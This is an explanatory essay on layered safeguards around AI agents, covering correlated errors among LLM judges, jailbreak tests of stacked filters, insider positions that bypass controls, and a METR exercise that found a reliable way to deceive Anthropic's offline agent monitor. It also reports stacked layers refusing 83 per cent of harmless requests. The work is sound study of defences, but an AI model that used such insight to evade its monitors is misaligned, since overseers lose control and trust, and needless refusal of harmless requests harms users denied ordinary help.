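Two layers built separately can still make the same mistakes. In a software experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a newer version of the test with AI-written programs. Taking a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

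AI models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors overlap most when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so the problem may grow. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a forecasting test in which the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

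*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for AI agents. Yang tested five checks that read an agent's proposed action and decide whether to allow it: a list of 174 written rules and four language models acting as judges. The test set had 560 actions that a good check should block.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of these actions, or 10.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.1 per cent. In fact both missed 29, or 5.2 per cent, so the second judge missed about half of what the first missed. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of all the actions and seven of the 59 that one of these judges missed. Together, the rules and that judge missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

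Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would let through the same share. By this measure, the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 layers. All four together are equivalent to about 1.65 if a request for human review counts as a miss. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. Mixing vendors may still help protect against a model that favours models like itself, but it does little about weaknesses the judges share.

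These figures come from one author's preprint, and nobody adapted the attacks to get past the checks. Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges tended to fail on the same cases, but had too little data to establish that their failures were independent. Even an independent layer can be weak, and the rules missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in a set of cases they weren't written for.

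How a test counts requests for human review matters especially for insiders. One judge missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions when sending an action to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8 per cent when it didn't. The lower figure makes sense only if the person who receives the request is honest, because a dishonest operator can approve her own action.

### Seven layers with one doing the work

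Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, against software that searched for jailbreaks. With no safeguards, 74 per cent of attacks succeeded. A separate model that classified requests and answers cut this to 3 per cent by itself. Another safeguard cut it to 65 per cent, and the remaining five made no clear difference. A user exempt from the classifier would still face six safeguards, but these would probably stop few attacks.

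Even the strong layer's performance depended on the kind of attack. A second kind, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the classifier 19 per cent of the time.

The layers also failed on many of the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this was mostly because some harmful requests are easier than others to get a model to answer, whichever safeguard is present. This difference accounted for 71 per cent of the association between the safeguards other than the classifier. In Yang's data, the equivalent share for pairs of judges ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the calculation. Two layers can therefore fail together even if they share no components.

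Adding layers also increases false alarms, as adding measures to an anomaly detector does. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full set of layers refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with the 60 per cent expected from testing each layer separately.

### The same safeguards from five positions

The original figure of one in 10,000 is the chance that an outsider gets past all four safeguards. The table repeats the calculation for people with more access. It keeps the assumptions that the safeguards fail independently and that each has a 10 per cent miss rate, so the results are illustrations, not estimates.

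| Position | Safeguards that remain | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger using the public service | All four | 1 in 10,000 |
| Author of a document the assistant reads | Output filter, approval, log review | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vetted user excused from both filters | Approval, log review | 1 in 100 |
| The same user, who can also approve the action | Log review | 1 in 10 |
| Operator who can change the filters, approve the action and edit the log | None | All |

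If the firm buys two more filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the stranger's chance of success falls to one in a million on the same assumptions. The vetted user's chance stays at one in 100 if the exemption covers the new filters. The operator can switch them off. The firm would then have spent its money on reducing the risk from strangers, which was already the lowest.

A single control outside the operator's reach would do more. If another team kept a copy of the log and caught 90 per cent of her attacks in time, she would succeed in one attack in ten instead of all of them. Two-party authorisation could have a similar effect, as long as she can't choose a friend as the second person.

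Even these figures overstate the firm's protection against the dishonest buyer. All four safeguards apply to her, but both filters would miss nearly every request she makes for supplier prices, so her position is closer to the vetted user's.

### More guards, more insiders

When the safeguards are people, each one added is another person who might betray the organisation. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines this risk, following calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It warns that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways.

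The first is a fault in one part that disables all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. A second engine can keep a plane flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy both. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures were of this destructive kind. If each engine had a 10 per cent chance of failing, far higher than in reality, adding a second would lower the chance of losing all power from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent, but a third would raise it to 11.5 per cent and a fourth to 15.1 per cent.

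A corrupt guard is the equivalent of an engine fire. If each guard independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of *n* guards is corrupt is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table also gives the chance that at least two are.

| Guards | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |

The middle column matters when any one person can do the harm alone, such as a guard opening a gate or any of a developer's fifty administrators switching off a filter. If two people must agree, the right-hand column is a better guide, though it still overstates the danger because the two corrupt people would have to find each other. The chance that both people in any particular pair are corrupt is one in 10,000.

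Real guards may not be independent. A corrupt guard may recruit a friend, or a gang may place several people through the same agency. If corrupt guards tend to come in groups, the same number of them will be spread over fewer sites, but those sites are more likely to have two who will cooperate.

Sagan's second problem is that people make less effort when they expect others to do the work. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. An approver at the firm might likewise read a request less carefully because a filter has already passed it and someone else will check the log.

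The third problem is that people take more risks when they think they have a backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a rocket joint. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer first wanted to delay the launch, but changed their minds after an official told them that a second seal would hold if the first leaked. The cold affected both seals. A firm might make the same mistake by giving an agent access to its payroll because four safeguards surround the agent.

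### How strong are Sagan's effects?

Matthew Bunn, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Sagan, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that these problems call for careful planning but don't show that adding guards is a mistake. He pointed out that a larger force can require two people for critical tasks. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty should make little difference. This reasoning about numbers applies to a gunfight, but not to a traitor who can quietly unlock a vault alone.

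Bunn also showed that Sagan's result depended heavily on his assumptions about shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.95 for every extra guard, and the force soon became almost 100 per cent effective. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth. Bunn proposed collecting it from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already carried out.

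Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three problems. Corrupt recruits made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made this worse. Riskier behaviour alone didn't reverse the benefit of adding guards, but it left the system more vulnerable to corrupt recruits. The simulation can't show how often this happens at real sites, because it starts from Sagan's ideas. Its result also assumes that the site hires more guards without getting better at supervising them. In a talk at Stanford's security centre (CISAC, 2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made both men realise how little good evidence on insiders existed.

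### Tests that start inside

A firm could test its own layers from each trusted position by giving one tester a buyer's account, another an exempted account, and a third an operator's account. Each would attack the whole system as it normally runs. Anthropic's paid red-teamers, by contrast, started outside and couldn't change the filters.

Testers can then remove one safeguard at a time and repeat the attacks. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks from the buyer's account succeed with all four safeguards on. If 21 succeed without the output filter and 200 without the approval step, the approval step stops about 180 attacks that the other three safeguards miss, and the output filter stops about one. Jing measured the value of a sandbox this way.

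If two layers stop the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, even though removing both could let many attacks through. Testers should therefore remove some pairs of layers as well as single ones. They should also let the attacker adapt after each removal, since an attack designed for one set of safeguards may be a poor test of another.

Scoring each layer alone can't replace these tests. When Yang added rules about cloud services to the rule list, the share of harmful actions that the list alone missed fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting requests for human review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing more when the list was combined with any three of the judges, because the judges had already caught those actions. A useful test report would give, for every position, the share of attacks that get past both layers in each pair and the share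 expected if the layers failed independently.

Showing that a defence rarely fails takes a very large test. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). After 300 failed attacks, a firm can't rule out a success rate of one in 100. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 failed attacks and no successes.

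Few published tests begin with an attacker who is already inside. Jing and Yang both assumed that the agent was already hostile, and the British government's sabotage tests gave models a job in a simulated company, but none of these tested a real company's defences. The mock attacks that Bunn describes at nuclear sites involve people trying to break in. Public tests in which the attacker is a vetted customer, an operator or a cloud company's administrator are even harder to find.

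The clearest example at an AI developer is an exercise METR (2026) ran with Anthropic. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its internal systems and answered his questions. METR published the main findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

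Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. One was a reliable way to deceive the offline monitor. He called this weakness a "single point of failure" because it could let a model avoid that monitoring completely. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it was much less likely to catch any particular attack. Later investigation would probably uncover most attacks unless the agent had tampered with the offline monitoring first, so the investigation and the monitor are not independent layers.

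METR concluded that none of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. One reason was that the agents knew little about the defences. When Rein asked models to distinguish good plans for evading the controls from bad ones, the best model was right 59 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A human researcher scored about 90 per cent on a sample of the same questions. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring rested on "security by obscurity". That confidence depended on agents not knowing how the system worked, but an engineer who had helped build it would already know.
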